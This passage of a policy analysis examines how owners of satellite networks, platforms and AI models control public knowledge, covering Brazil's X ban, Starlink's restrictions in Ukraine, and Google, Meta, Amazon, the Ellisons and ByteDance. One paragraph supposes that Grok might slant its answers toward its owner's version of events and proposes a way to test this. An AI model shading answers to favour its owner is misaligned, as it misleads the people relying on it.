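Brazil could have punished Starlink, but a long fight could have hurt voters and public bodies that had nothing to do with X. An Anatel board member said the regulator could eventually have seized equipment at Starlink's 23 ground stations, according to ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*. But Starlink was the only available connection in some remote areas. Souza and Grecchi (2024), in *Multas pagas e contas de X e Starlink liberadas*, list the armed forces and electoral courts among its customers, and municipal elections were five weeks away. Starlink gave in before it was clear whether the government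 would accept the risk of harming them.

The court had more concrete leverage through Starlink. X had dismissed its staff in Brazil, and Moraes wrote that the money he had frozen in its accounts would not cover the fines. Starlink still had customers, equipment, bank accounts and a licence there. Human Rights Watch cites Brazilian press reports that Musk seemed to have backed down because of the damage to Starlink. The dates only partly support this, because Starlink's accounts were free again by September 14, a week before X met the court's remaining demands. X had also been without its Brazilian audience for three weeks by the time it complied, which may have mattered as much.

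Brazil may be less dependent on Starlink next time. *China's SpaceSail to challenge Elon Musk's Starlink in Brazil* (Carvalho, 2024) reported in November that SpaceSail, a Chinese satellite company, planned to start service there in 2026. A second provider would make a threat to Starlink's licence more believable.

### Whether X and Starlink were one group

Companies normally aren't liable for each other's debts, even if they share an owner, but Moraes relied on exceptions. Brazilian labour law makes companies in the same group jointly liable to workers, and courts have applied similar reasoning in civil and tax cases. Article 50 of the Civil Code also lets a judge disregard a company's separate legal status when someone has abused it. To define a group, Moraes quoted the legal scholar Tércio Sampaio Ferraz Júnior, whose test is "dominant influence", one business's power to shape another's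 economic planning. Moraes found that Musk commanded all the companies and that their aims converged.

His opinion shows at length that Starlink's Brazilian companies belong to SpaceX and that Musk controls SpaceX, with 78.7% of the votes according to an American regulatory filing. Neither point was much in doubt. The opinion gives far less evidence that X and Starlink ran their businesses together. It also puts Musk's stake in X's parent at 9.2%, apparently the stake he held before he bought Twitter. Since 2019, under Article 50, belonging to a group has not by itself been a reason to ignore a company's separate status.

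Critics focused on who owned Starlink rather than who controlled it. Gazeta do Povo put Musk's share of the company at 42% and called him a minority shareholder. He could still control it, because some SpaceX shares carry extra votes. But ownership matters for fairness, because if other investors owned 58% of Starlink, they bore about 6.4 million reais of X's fines, unless X paid Starlink back.

Starlink also complained that it never had a proper hearing and that the order was "issued in secret" (Axios, *Musk slams Brazil judge over Starlink frozen accounts, X shutdown threat*, 2024). The court treated the ruling that the companies were one group as final because they had been notified and hadn't appealed in time. Starlink appealed on August 30, arguing that it was not part of the case against X, but Justice Cristiano Zanin rejected the appeal. Fortune (2024) reports that the panel that upheld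 the ban didn't discuss the freeze, although the opinion it endorsed relies on the finding that the companies were one group.

The 2026 merger removes most of the factual dispute. X and Starlink now have the same parent, so a judge would no longer need a broad test of influence to call them a group. Starlink could still argue that one subsidiary doesn't owe another's fines, but its other investors would have less reason to object, since they now own part of X too.

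SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the episode the "Brazil Asset Seizure" and presents it as an example of the danger from "unstable, capricious, or malicious legal regimes". It stresses that X was then "only affiliated with Mr. Musk", and warns that the same thing could happen again, in Brazil or elsewhere, and that SpaceX might never recover the assets. The passage leaves out Starlink's refusal to block X. It also attributes the risk to the conduct of shareholders and affiliated businesses, which is out of date for X because X is now a SpaceX subsidiary.

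### Defiance or overreach

Justice Flávio Dino, who voted for the ban, wrote that economic power and a large bank account don't put anyone beyond a court's reach (Brasil de Fato). Considerable evidence supports this view. Google and Meta received orders to block accounts in the same investigation and, according to Moraes, obeyed them on time. Brazil's prosecutor general, Paulo Gonet, cited a press report that Musk had complied with hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey without complaint. If that is right, Musk was choosing which governments to obey, which is hard to present as a principle of free speech.

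Gonet added that a company may appeal against an order but may not simply disregard it. X could have obeyed under protest, but it had little chance of getting a court to consider its objections. On August 16 the court's panel had dismissed an appeal by X in a similar case, ruling that X had no standing to contest the blocking of somebody else's account. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Brazil’s Recent Decisions on X and VPN use* objects that the account holders, who alone may appeal, won't always get the notice they need to do so.

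Human Rights Watch blames both sides, saying that Musk had dismissed nearly all of X's moderation and policy staff in Brazil and that the court then stepped in to fill the gap. It also criticises Moraes for suspending whole accounts indefinitely when he could have ordered the removal of particular posts, and for closing a platform without any sign that he had weighed its users' rights. Journalists lost a source, and Brazilians couldn't follow or join discussions on X about the forest fires then burning across the country. According to InternetLab (2024), one member of the panel, Justice Luiz Fux, would not have penalised people who had never been part of the case unless they used X to defy the ruling with unconstitutional statements.

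The US House Judiciary Committee says Moraes regularly ordered platforms to remove content worldwide, often from critics of the court. Such an order would let one judge decide what people in other countries can read, which is itself a form of narrative control.

A court needs some way to enforce its orders against a platform that has closed its office and says it won't obey. Blocking the platform does that, though it seriously harms users. Freezing Starlink's accounts is harder to defend, because Moraes did so before anyone had ordered Starlink to block X, when the company had not disobeyed any order.

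### Starlink during Iran's shutdown

A satellite network can also protect public knowledge by carrying traffic that a government wants stopped. On January 8, 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran's government cut off almost all internet access. Some Iranians stayed online through smuggled Starlink terminals, which are illegal there, and sent out videos of the crackdown. The authorities jammed the signal and searched for dishes. Activists who help Iranians get online said SpaceX had waived its fees.

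In Iran, Starlink carried traffic that the government had blocked, which is technically what it had briefly insisted on doing in Brazil. The cases differ in what each government blocked and who could challenge it. Brazil blocked only X, under a published order that a panel of judges reviewed. Iran's shutdown cut off nearly every online source at once, and Starlink restored all of them for its users, including many with no connection to Musk.

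Both decisions were still SpaceX's to make. Neither Iranians nor Brazilians had a say in whether the service stayed on. The US government has some say, because SpaceX needs its authorisation to provide service in certain countries under sanctions. SpaceX didn't need a social platform or an AI model to help Iranians, and it owned neither at the time.

### If X and Starlink had had unrelated owners

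If Starlink had been independent of Musk, most of the Brazilian dispute would have gone the same way. X would have received the same orders, and Musk could still have refused them, closed X's Brazilian office and lost his audience there. But Starlink would almost certainly have blocked X, as every other provider did. The court would have had no reason to freeze Starlink's accounts, and Starlink gave that freeze as its reason for refusing to block X.

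But the court would have been weaker if X and Starlink had had separate owners. It could have taken only 7.3 million of the 18.35 million reais it collected in September, and it would have had no satellite business to pressure. X might have held out longer. In this case, common control gave the state at least as much leverage over Musk as it gave him over the state.

Brazil is a large market where most people connect through other companies, so it could threaten Starlink without cutting off most of its population. A government whose hospitals, army and voters all relied on Starlink would have much more reason to hesitate before fining X. In either country, the people most exposed are those with no other connection, such as a family in the Amazon that could have lost internet access because of fines against X even if it had never used the platform.

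## Ukraine, 2022 to 2026: who decides when Starlink works

Ukraine depends on Starlink far more than Brazil did. SpaceX switched the service on there in February 2022, days into Russia's full-scale invasion, after the minister Mykhailo Fedorov appealed for it. Ukrainian forces now use it on land, at sea and in the air. Musk wrote in October 2026 that the front line "would collapse immediately" without it. Several times since 2022, the service has stopped working where or when Ukraine's army needed it, and accounts still conflict over who decided this.

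### What a satellite operator can control

Each Starlink dish identifies itself to the network, and SpaceX needs to know where it is to serve it. The company can therefore refuse service to one dish, or to every dish that isn't on an approved list. It can refuse service outside a set area, which engineers call geofencing. It can cut off any dish that moves faster than a set speed, which affects dishes on drones far more than dishes on houses. It can also limit bandwidth so that a connection carries text messages but not video. People could then report an attack but not send footage of it.

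SpaceX can see where a dish is, when it is on, how much data passes through it and which servers it contacts. It can usually also see the names of the websites a user visits, unless the user hides them with a virtual private network. For a reporter or a soldier near the front, the dish's location may be the most sensitive of these details.

Encryption prevents SpaceX from reading or rewriting most of what passes through. When someone opens a newspaper's website, the browser first checks a certificate showing that the server really belongs to the newspaper. The browser and the server then agree on a secret key that the companies between them can't work out. They use it to scramble the page and to attach a short code to each piece of it. If anyone changes a single character on the way, the code no longer matches and the browser rejects the data. SpaceX could block the page or delay it, but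 it couldn't change a death toll from twenty to two. The exceptions are the few sites that still don't use encryption. (Starlink also encrypts its radio signal, but that protects users from Russian eavesdroppers and not from SpaceX.)

### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. The drones relied on Starlink and lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea during the attack. Musk replied on X that coverage had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. American sanctions on Crimea were another obstacle to activating it.

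Isaacson then corrected the story, saying that he had misunderstood when the policy began and that Musk "now says" it was already in place and the Ukrainians didn't know. The timing matters because declining to extend a service into occupied territory is easier to defend than cutting it off in the middle of an operation. But the correction rests largely on Musk's account. The public hasn't seen SpaceX's records, which would show when it set the boundary.

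The accounts of Kherson conflict more sharply. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Its sources said that at least a hundred terminals lost service, troops could not reach one another and an attempt to encircle a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. If Reuters is right, Musk ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian operation in Kherson, roughly as Isaacson had mistakenly said he did in Crimea.

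SpaceX was then providing much of the service at its own expense, and no American law set out who could authorise or restrain its military use. By June 2023 the Pentagon was paying for the service, which might have been expected to settle who was in charge of it.

### The list that cut off Russian forces

Russian forces had also acquired Starlink terminals, some through other countries. Early in 2026, Ukrainian officials reported that Russia was installing them on attack drones, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Geofencing couldn't solve this, because the two armies were using the same network a few kilometres apart. In February, SpaceX cut off every terminal in Ukraine that wasn't on an approved list. Russian units had come to rely on the service, so the cutoff badly disrupted their communications.

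Ukraine wanted this restriction and gained from it. The restriction also shows that SpaceX can choose which individual dishes stay online. If the company knows which dish a newsroom uses, it can cut off that newsroom and leave the rest of the town connected.

### The speed limit of October 2026

Overnight on October 13, Ukrainian units began to lose their Starlink connections on fast-moving equipment, without advance notice. By the middle of that week the terminals worked again, but only at up to 160 kilometres per hour. The Record reports that some drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds even at 110 to 120 kilometres per hour. Flying more slowly kept the connection but made the drones easier to shoot down, and some medium-range strike drones cannot take off at those lower speeds.

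The limit also weakened Ukraine's air defences. An ordinary Shahed attack drone flies at about 185 kilometres per hour and the jet-powered version is faster, so an interceptor limited to 160 can't catch either. Ukraine's defence ministry announced on October 24 that full service was back, with stable connections above 400 kilometres per hour, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026).

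The restrictions came while President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. He blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. Ravid (2026) reports in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* that President Zelensky saw the restrictions as retaliation by Trump and Musk. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't establish it.

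Musk first wrote on X that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, and that the military and ultimately the president decided any limits on it. Administration officials denied this and said the government didn't control SpaceX. On October 15, however, two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House. They said Defense Department leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026)). A senior American official answered that the president had never made such a request, which didn't rule out a request from someone else in the White House.

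Five days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown, according to Daily Maverick's *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports* (2026). Sources gave much the same account in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. The *Journal* said Musk and Trump discussed the decision afterwards, and some sources said they had also spoken beforehand, according to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine's military Starlink service?* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested SpaceX could impose limits under its own terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said decisions about access belonged to the company. But Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk. Trump said he hadn't done it and didn't think Musk had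 either.

On October 24, Musk changed his emphasis, saying that Ukraine had used commercial Starlink for offensive drone strikes, in breach of the service's terms, and that SpaceX had closed the loophole the week before. "We simply enforced our terms," he said (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine’s satellite links on Saturday morning*). Ukrainian officials disputed that they had broken the terms (Scripps News, 2026, *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms*).

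The reports about the White House and about Musk may both be right. Someone in the White House could have asked for the slowdown and Musk could have agreed to it, which is close to what Zelensky said on October 18. In that case, both sides' denials would be incomplete. But the accounts are anonymous, and the officials who spoke to Reuters didn't say who had made the decision or carried it out.

### Why it matters whether the service was Starlink or Starshield

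Musk's two explanations don't strictly contradict each other, because the first was about Starshield and the second about commercial Starlink. Ukraine uses both. According to Ravid, it uses Starlink for communications, logistics and defensive drones, and Starshield, which the US government controls, for offensive operations.

The division is less clear in practice, because the name Starshield covers two kinds of product. The Pentagon and American intelligence agencies have bought dedicated satellites from SpaceX, including a spy constellation. Ukraine uses a Starshield service that the US government buys for it and that runs on ordinary Starlink satellites, according to Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. Musk's statement that the government owns and controls Starshield may therefore be true of the dedicated satellites but misleading about the service that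 slowed down. Himes says that using commercial satellites does not entitle SpaceX to change a government service on its own.

The later explanation has gaps too. Enforcing the commercial terms wouldn't explain why Starshield, the service on which Ukrainian units reported the problem, slowed down. Musk also described the terms loosely when he said that commercial Starlink was for "civilian or defensive use". Under the terms quoted in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026), it is "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry". Read strictly, that also covers an interceptor protecting an apartment block. SpaceX had known for years that Ukraine's army used its network to fly drones, so the wording gave it a reason to restrict the service at almost any time.

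### The second disruption and the questions from Congress

On November 12, Zelensky and the Ukrainian military reported new disruptions to Starshield along the whole front line and in occupied territory. Zelensky said they were systematic speed restrictions, not random errors. SpaceX told Axios that this was false and nothing had changed. Unlike in October, the two sides disagreed about whether there was any restriction. Ukraine can measure when its drones lose contact, but only SpaceX can show whether it changed a setting.

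The next day Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons asked Musk, in a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), which restrictions had affected Ukraine since October 1, when each took effect, under what authority, and whether anyone outside SpaceX had directed it. They also told him to preserve the contracts, the network logs, the names of the people who made each change, and any messages between SpaceX, the White House and the Pentagon. Answers were due by November 30, but none from SpaceX had become public by December 6.

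Other attempts to find out have also stalled. In October, nine senators, four of them Republicans, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. He sent them to the department's policy office, which called the disruptions a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force. He then declined the request, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). More than a week after the first disruption, Ukraine's top diplomat in Washington was still waiting to hear from either the Pentagon or SpaceX, according to Raufoglu's *Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe*.

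Himes wrote to Musk on November 20 that his staff had asked for a briefing several times and received no substantive response. He has more leverage than the senators because he is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January. Mollman (2026) explains in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* that Himes could use the annual intelligence bill to withhold money from particular SpaceX projects until the company meets set conditions. Congress hasn't imposed any such limit, and Himes may not have the votes. The government would also struggle to replace SpaceX in the short term, so cutting the company's funding could hurt both sides.

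Some Republicans share the concern. *Elon Musk’s influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Representative Brian Fitzpatrick wants Congress to question Musk and Hegseth together. Michael McCaul, another Republican, said lawmakers still didn't know whether Musk or the administration was responsible.

### What the restrictions did to public knowledge

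The October speed limit was a military matter and probably had little direct effect on what the public could learn. It caused problems for moving equipment, but not for fixed dishes like those on the roofs of hospitals and newsrooms. Most Ukrainian civilians use cable or mobile networks because Starlink is expensive.

A complete cutoff would have a different effect in places where those networks have failed. During the siege of Mariupol in 2022, the trapped defenders used Starlink to publish photographs and videos of what was happening there. In Lysychansk and Severodonetsk, which had lost phone coverage that spring, Starlink was the only secure connection for civilians as well as soldiers. If SpaceX had switched it off, people elsewhere would have had to rely much more on Russia's account of those battles, even without SpaceX writing or altering any reports.

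A satellite network's owner can stop witnesses from describing a battle by cutting their connection, but cannot control what they report while connected. A cutoff is also harder to hide than a slanted answer from an AI model, because the people it affects notice within minutes.

SpaceX also has power over what the public can learn about the dispute, because it holds the records that would show who set the speed limit and on whose instructions. Nearly two months later, the public had only denials and anonymous sources. The government hasn't published its own records either. Whoever gave the order, SpaceX carried it out and can withhold some of the best evidence until a court or Congress compels the company to release it.

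Dependence could also make people careful about what they say. An official whose troops need Starlink has a reason not to criticise its owner. In this case the effect can't have been very strong, since Zelensky said in an interview while the limit was in force that both SpaceX and the United States were responsible and that the restrictions would cost lives. He was much more conciliatory on the day the service came back, thanking Trump, Congress and the media. But a president with the world's attention risks less by being blunt than a local commander or a charity that relies on donated terminals.

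### Whether owning X helped Musk tell his side

Musk used X, where he has a very large audience, to make both of his main claims about the October restrictions. The reporting by Newsweek and Axios and the letters from Congress contain no evidence that owning the platform helped him control the story. But they don't examine how X's recommender ranked his posts, so they can't rule out a boost.

Musk would have had much of this reach without owning X. Anyone with an account can post there, and newspapers would have quoted the head of SpaceX wherever he spoke. Zelensky also used X, where he posted a video announcing the return of the service. Nor did Musk's version of events become the accepted one. Fitzpatrick rejected Musk's accusation that Zelensky had lied, and the reports that Musk gave the order himself circulated widely enough for members of Congress to cite them.

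Researchers could look for a subtler effect by comparing the view counts of Musk's posts about Starlink with those of his other posts that drew similar numbers of replies and likes, and doing the same for Zelensky's. They could also ask Grok and several rival chatbots who ordered the speed limit, and check whether Grok's answers favour Musk's version. If both the feed and Grok favoured Musk, SpaceX would have restricted a service and then slanted two of the places where people go to find out why, which is a harm specific to combined ownership.

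The owner's power over Starlink doesn't depend on also controlling a social platform and an AI model. The Crimea and Kherson decisions came before Musk bought Twitter and before xAI existed. SpaceX could have imposed the same speed limit in October 2026 even if it had never owned either.

### How soon others could replace Starlink

Governments were looking for alternatives before October 2026, and the restrictions gave them another reason. In a letter to the White House, members of Congress warned that the European Commission and India already had goals to reduce their reliance on American technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They argued that foreign customers would now conclude that such technology was unreliable at best.

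The closest working substitute is OneWeb, a network of about 650 satellites. It belongs to the French company Eutelsat, in which the French and British governments own shares. Eutelsat's chief executive said in April 2025 that Germany was paying for the company's service in Ukraine, where fewer than 1,000 of its terminals were in use, and that the company hoped to reach between 5,000 and 10,000. Ukraine had about 50,000 Starlink terminals at the time. OneWeb has much less capacity than Starlink, and its terminals tend to be larger and more expensive, which makes them a poor fit for small drones.

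The European Union is planning its own network, IRIS², with about 290 satellites. When the Commission signed the contract in December 2024, it expected full service around 2030. Amazon is building a larger constellation, but relying on it would mean depending on another American company. In the United States, Representative Mike Turner expects a vigorous debate in the next Congress about whether the Pentagon should have its own system, but he gave no plan or date for such a system.

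Ukraine's drone units will therefore probably need Starlink for several more years. Protecting the flow of news should take less time, because it requires far fewer terminals and they can stay in one place. A few hundred OneWeb terminals in newsrooms, hospitals and town halls near the front could keep reports and video coming out of those towns if SpaceX cut off Starlink.

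## Google, Meta, Amazon and the Ellison family: other owners of several layers

Other owners besides SpaceX control several of the channels people learn from. Google and Meta each run an AI model alongside platforms with billions of users. Amazon rents computing power to much of the internet and is building a competitor to Starlink, and its founder owns a national newspaper. The Ellison family has controlled both CBS News and CNN since October 2026, and the family's software company, Oracle, owns part of TikTok's American business. If these owners have the same powers as Musk, the SpaceX merger added little new.

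### Who holds what

The person who controls a company often owns only a small part of it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a US Justice Department legal opinion, points out that people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta because his shares carry extra votes, though other investors hold most of the stock. The table therefore lists votes, with approximate figures in the last column, and includes SpaceX for comparison.

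| Owner | AI model | Platforms and news outlets | Network, cloud or devices | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Grok | X | Starlink | Elon Musk, 82% |
| Google | Gemini | Search, YouTube | Android, cloud | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half between them |
| Meta | Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Quest headsets, smart glasses | Mark Zuckerberg, 60% |
| Amazon | Nova, Alexa | Prime Video, Twitch | Cloud, Leo satellites | Nobody; Jeff Bezos has less than 10% |
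| Bezos personally | None | *Washington Post* | None | Bezos, all |
| Ellison family | None at the frontier | CBS, CNN, Oracle's 15% of TikTok's US venture | Oracle's cloud | The family controls the parent of CBS and CNN; Larry Ellison has 40% of Oracle |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Douyin, TikTok outside the US, 19.9% of the US venture | Cloud | Private company that the Chinese state can direct |

No other owner in the table combines a frontier model, a large social platform and a working consumer internet network. Google comes closest in practice. Android isn't a network, but it runs on more than three billion devices, and Google strongly influences which search engine and assistant their users see first. Amazon will have a network once enough Leo satellites are in orbit, but it has no social platform comparable to X.

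### Google's AI answers and visits to news sites

Google Search often puts an answer written by Gemini above its links, so people encounter the model without choosing it. Google said in July 2025 that these answers reached two billion people a month, about three times the number who used the Gemini app that autumn.

People who see such an answer are less likely to visit a website. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, tracked 900 American adults for a month. They clicked an ordinary link on 8% of the pages with an AI summary and 15% of the pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on only 1% of the pages that had one, which supports Mitra and colleagues' worry that users won't check what a model tells them.

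The gap probably overstates the effect, because Google is more likely to show summaries for simple questions, which need fewer clicks anyway. Google also disputed Pew's method and said its total clicks to websites had stayed fairly stable. But news sites seem to have done worse than the average site. The Reuters Institute reported in January 2026 that visits from Google searches to more than 2,500 news sites had fallen by about a third over the previous year. Some of that loss may come from people switching to chatbots or video.

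Publishers find it harder to refuse an AI developer the use of their articles when it also owns a search engine. At the end of 2025, a newspaper couldn't keep its articles out of Google's AI answers without also giving up much of its visibility in ordinary search. The European Commission opened an investigation into this in December 2025. An AI developer with no search engine has no search traffic to withhold, so it has to persuade publishers, pay them or risk a lawsuit. Among these companies, this is the clearest case of common ownership giving leverage that a separate owner would lack.

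Google has previously used its search engine to favour another of its services. In 2017 the European Commission fined it €2.4 billion for placing its own shopping comparisons at the top of the results while its software demoted competitors. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, on the fourth page. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

Favouring a candidate in the same way could be effective. *The search engine manipulation effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports that, in experiments with more than 4,500 undecided voters in the United States and India, putting pages favourable to one candidate first in search results could raise support for that candidate by 20% or more. Many participants didn't notice the bias. But the experiments used a mock search engine, and voters in a real campaign also hear from friends, television and the candidates themselves. There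 is also little sign that Google favours candidates in this way. *The Economist* tested a year of Google's news results in 2019 and found that they favoured widely read and accurate outlets, but not left-wing ones.

### What Meta's size makes possible

About 3.5 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day in autumn 2025. At that scale, an effect too small to matter on most platforms can decide an election. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had said they'd voted. Bond and colleagues (2012) estimated in *Nature* that the experiment produced 340,000 extra votes, or about one for every 180 people who saw the reminder. Facebook showed it to people of all parties, but a company that showed it only to one party's supporters could gain votes for that party without changing anyone's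 opinion. Most users would have no way of knowing.

Larger experiments found less influence on what people think. In 2020, Guess and colleagues moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the presidential election. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that this didn't significantly change the users' polarisation or political knowledge. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found an effect only when people started using the algorithm. The Meta experiment tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off, so it doesn't rule out earlier influence.

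Meta openly used its size against the Canadian government in 2023. After Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated a year later that Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. The block was in force during the summer 2023 wildfires, when people urgently needed local news. Meta didn't need an AI model or a satellite network to do this, and a company with no dominant shareholder might have done the same to avoid the payments.

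Zuckerberg's personal control was more visible in January 2025, when he announced in a video, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and recommend more political posts. In October 2026, with Democrats heading for a large midterm victory, Meta parted ways with Joel Kaplan, the Republican who had championed those changes. Passantino (2026) interprets this in *Big Tech's Left Turn* as a gesture to the party about to take over Congress. If so, Zuckerberg adapts to whoever is in power. That makes a lasting slant towards one party less likely, but it makes Meta a poor check on the government of the day.

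Meta is linking its AI model more closely to its feeds. Since December 2025, it has used conversations with Meta AI in most countries to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Someone who asks Meta AI about a strike may see more posts about it. Meta has also tried to keep competing AI assistants out of WhatsApp, which would give users one fewer way to check Meta AI's answers.

### Bezos and the *Washington Post*

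Bezos bought the *Post* in 2013 with his own money. Days before the 2024 election, he stopped it from endorsing a presidential candidate, after its editorial staff had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris. In February 2025 he announced that its opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets, leaving opposing views to other papers, and the opinion editor resigned.

*Post* readers reacted much more strongly than the audiences of the stations Sinclair bought. NPR reported that more than 250,000 people, about a tenth of the paper's digital subscribers, cancelled within days of the decision not to endorse. These readers knew what had been decided and by whom, and they were paying for the news separately. People who get a slanted answer from a search engine or a feed usually have none of these advantages.

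On the day the *Post* announced that it wouldn't endorse anyone, executives of Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, met Trump. Bezos said he hadn't known about the meeting in advance and denied any bargain, and nobody has shown that there was one. But an owner whose other companies want government contracts has a reason to keep his newspaper from annoying the government, and readers can't easily tell whether he acted on it.

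The pressure can also start with the government. When Amazon lost a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2019, it argued in court that Trump had interfered because he disliked Bezos and the *Post*. The Pentagon cancelled the contract before a court ruled on that claim. If Amazon was right, its shareholders lost money because of articles in a newspaper the company didn't own, much as Starlink paid X's fines in Brazil. The *Post*'s newsroom has still reported critically on Amazon. In 2024 it investigated why Alexa had given reasons to vote for Harris but not for Trump. Amazon called the difference an error.

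Amazon's cloud gives it a power closer to Starlink's. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social platform popular with Trump's supporters, saying that Parler had failed to remove calls for violence. Parler was offline for about five weeks. Google and Apple had already removed it from their app stores. The three companies' separate ownership gave Parler little protection, because all three acted against it within days.

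### The Ellisons: CBS, CNN and a share of TikTok

David Ellison's company, Skydance, took over Paramount, the parent of CBS, in August 2025. Paramount completed its $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, the parent of CNN, on October 6, 2026, and the combined company took the name Skydance (Fischer, 2026, *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance*). David's father, Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle and is an ally of Trump, promised billions of dollars to support the purchase.

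The family's control is close to complete. According to an April 2026 filing by Paramount, one holding company had all the voting shares, and the Ellisons owned about 77.5% of it. Four of the ten board members were independent. A shareholder lawsuit, Robbins's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), describes a company charter that gave David Ellison and a longtime adviser to his father 11 board votes each. Together they had 22 of the 30 votes, as the other eight directors had one each. The other class of shares is essentially non-voting, so the new investors who helped pay for Warner could put in billions without gaining much say.

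It is less clear which Ellison makes the final decisions. The family told regulators in 2024 that David, not his father Larry, would control its votes, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *David Ellison, not Larry, to control family’s Paramount stake after deal* (2024). But Larry supplied much of the money, and David might find it hard to refuse him.

The Paramount takeover needed the Trump administration's approval while Trump was suing CBS over how its programme *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Harris. Paramount settled for $16 million, and the administration then approved the takeover. Ellison then made Bari Weiss, an opinion journalist, editor-in-chief of CBS News. In December 2025 she postponed a *60 Minutes* report on Venezuelans whom the administration had deported to a prison in El Salvador. Weiss said the report wasn't ready, while its correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, called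 the decision political. CBS broadcast the report a month later. In May 2026 Weiss dismissed Alfonsi, along with another correspondent, the programme's executive producer and others.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Feeling It, Big Time* reports that the programme's ratings were 9% higher than the previous season's when the dismissals came, so a shrinking audience doesn't explain them. The dismissals weren't necessarily political, though, since new editors often replace people. Spinnato's *Ellison Dodges 60 Minutes Question* (2026) reports that Ellison said in November he wants news that is "down the middle".

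CBS News and CNN still have separate editors. According to Katz (2026), in *Mark Thompson Stays Atop CNN as Skydance Keeps Bari Weiss*, Weiss has no authority over CNN, but she and Thompson both report directly to Ellison and his co-chief executive. Darcy (2026), in *Ellison Leaves His Mark*, writes that Thompson hadn't finalised a new contract when the deal closed. Robbins's lawsuit, citing press reports, alleges that the Ellisons promised the administration sweeping changes at CNN, but no court has tested that claim.

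A dozen state attorneys general sued to stop the Warner deal, but they based the case on competition in films and cable television. They settled in return for commitments such as a minimum number of cinema releases. Fischer reports that at least one of them had wanted Skydance to sell CBS and CNN. Britain's review of Sky News was meant to address concerns about news ownership that a competition case leaves out, and American merger law has no close equivalent.

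The family's position is weaker at TikTok, which about 200 million Americans use, according to Reuters. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX together own 45% of the venture that has run the app in the United States since January 2026, so Oracle can't outvote the other owners alone. But Oracle stores American users' data and oversees the security of the recommender, which the venture is retraining. In the venture's first week, users complained that TikTok was suppressing posts critical of the administration. The company blamed a power cut at a data centre. No evidence shows that the Ellisons influenced the feed, though they now have a reason and perhaps some means to do so.

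Skydance also has about $87.5 billion in debt and has to keep its viewers to pay its lenders. That debt may therefore restrain its owners better than the board does. Bezos, by contrast, can afford to lose *Post* subscribers indefinitely.

### ByteDance and the Chinese state

At ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, the government can overrule the owners. International investors hold about 60% of the company, and its founder and employees own most of the rest. But Chinese law requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work, as the Office of Legal Counsel notes. In 2021 a state body acquired 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and the right to appoint a director.

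The Chinese government has used this kind of power openly. In April 2018, regulators made ByteDance shut down a popular joke-sharing app. Zhang Yiming had founded ByteDance and was running it, but he had no real choice. He apologised in public for failing to promote "socialist core values" and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

Evidence of the state's influence on TikTok outside China is weaker. For *Information manipulation on TikTok*, Finkelstein and colleagues (2025) used new accounts to search the app for subjects such as Tibet and Tiananmen. The results contained nearly three times as many posts favourable to the Chinese Communist Party as critical ones, although users liked and commented on the critical posts almost four times as much. Ranking by engagement alone probably would not produce that result. However, pro-government accounts may simply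 post more, and the study found no order from Beijing.

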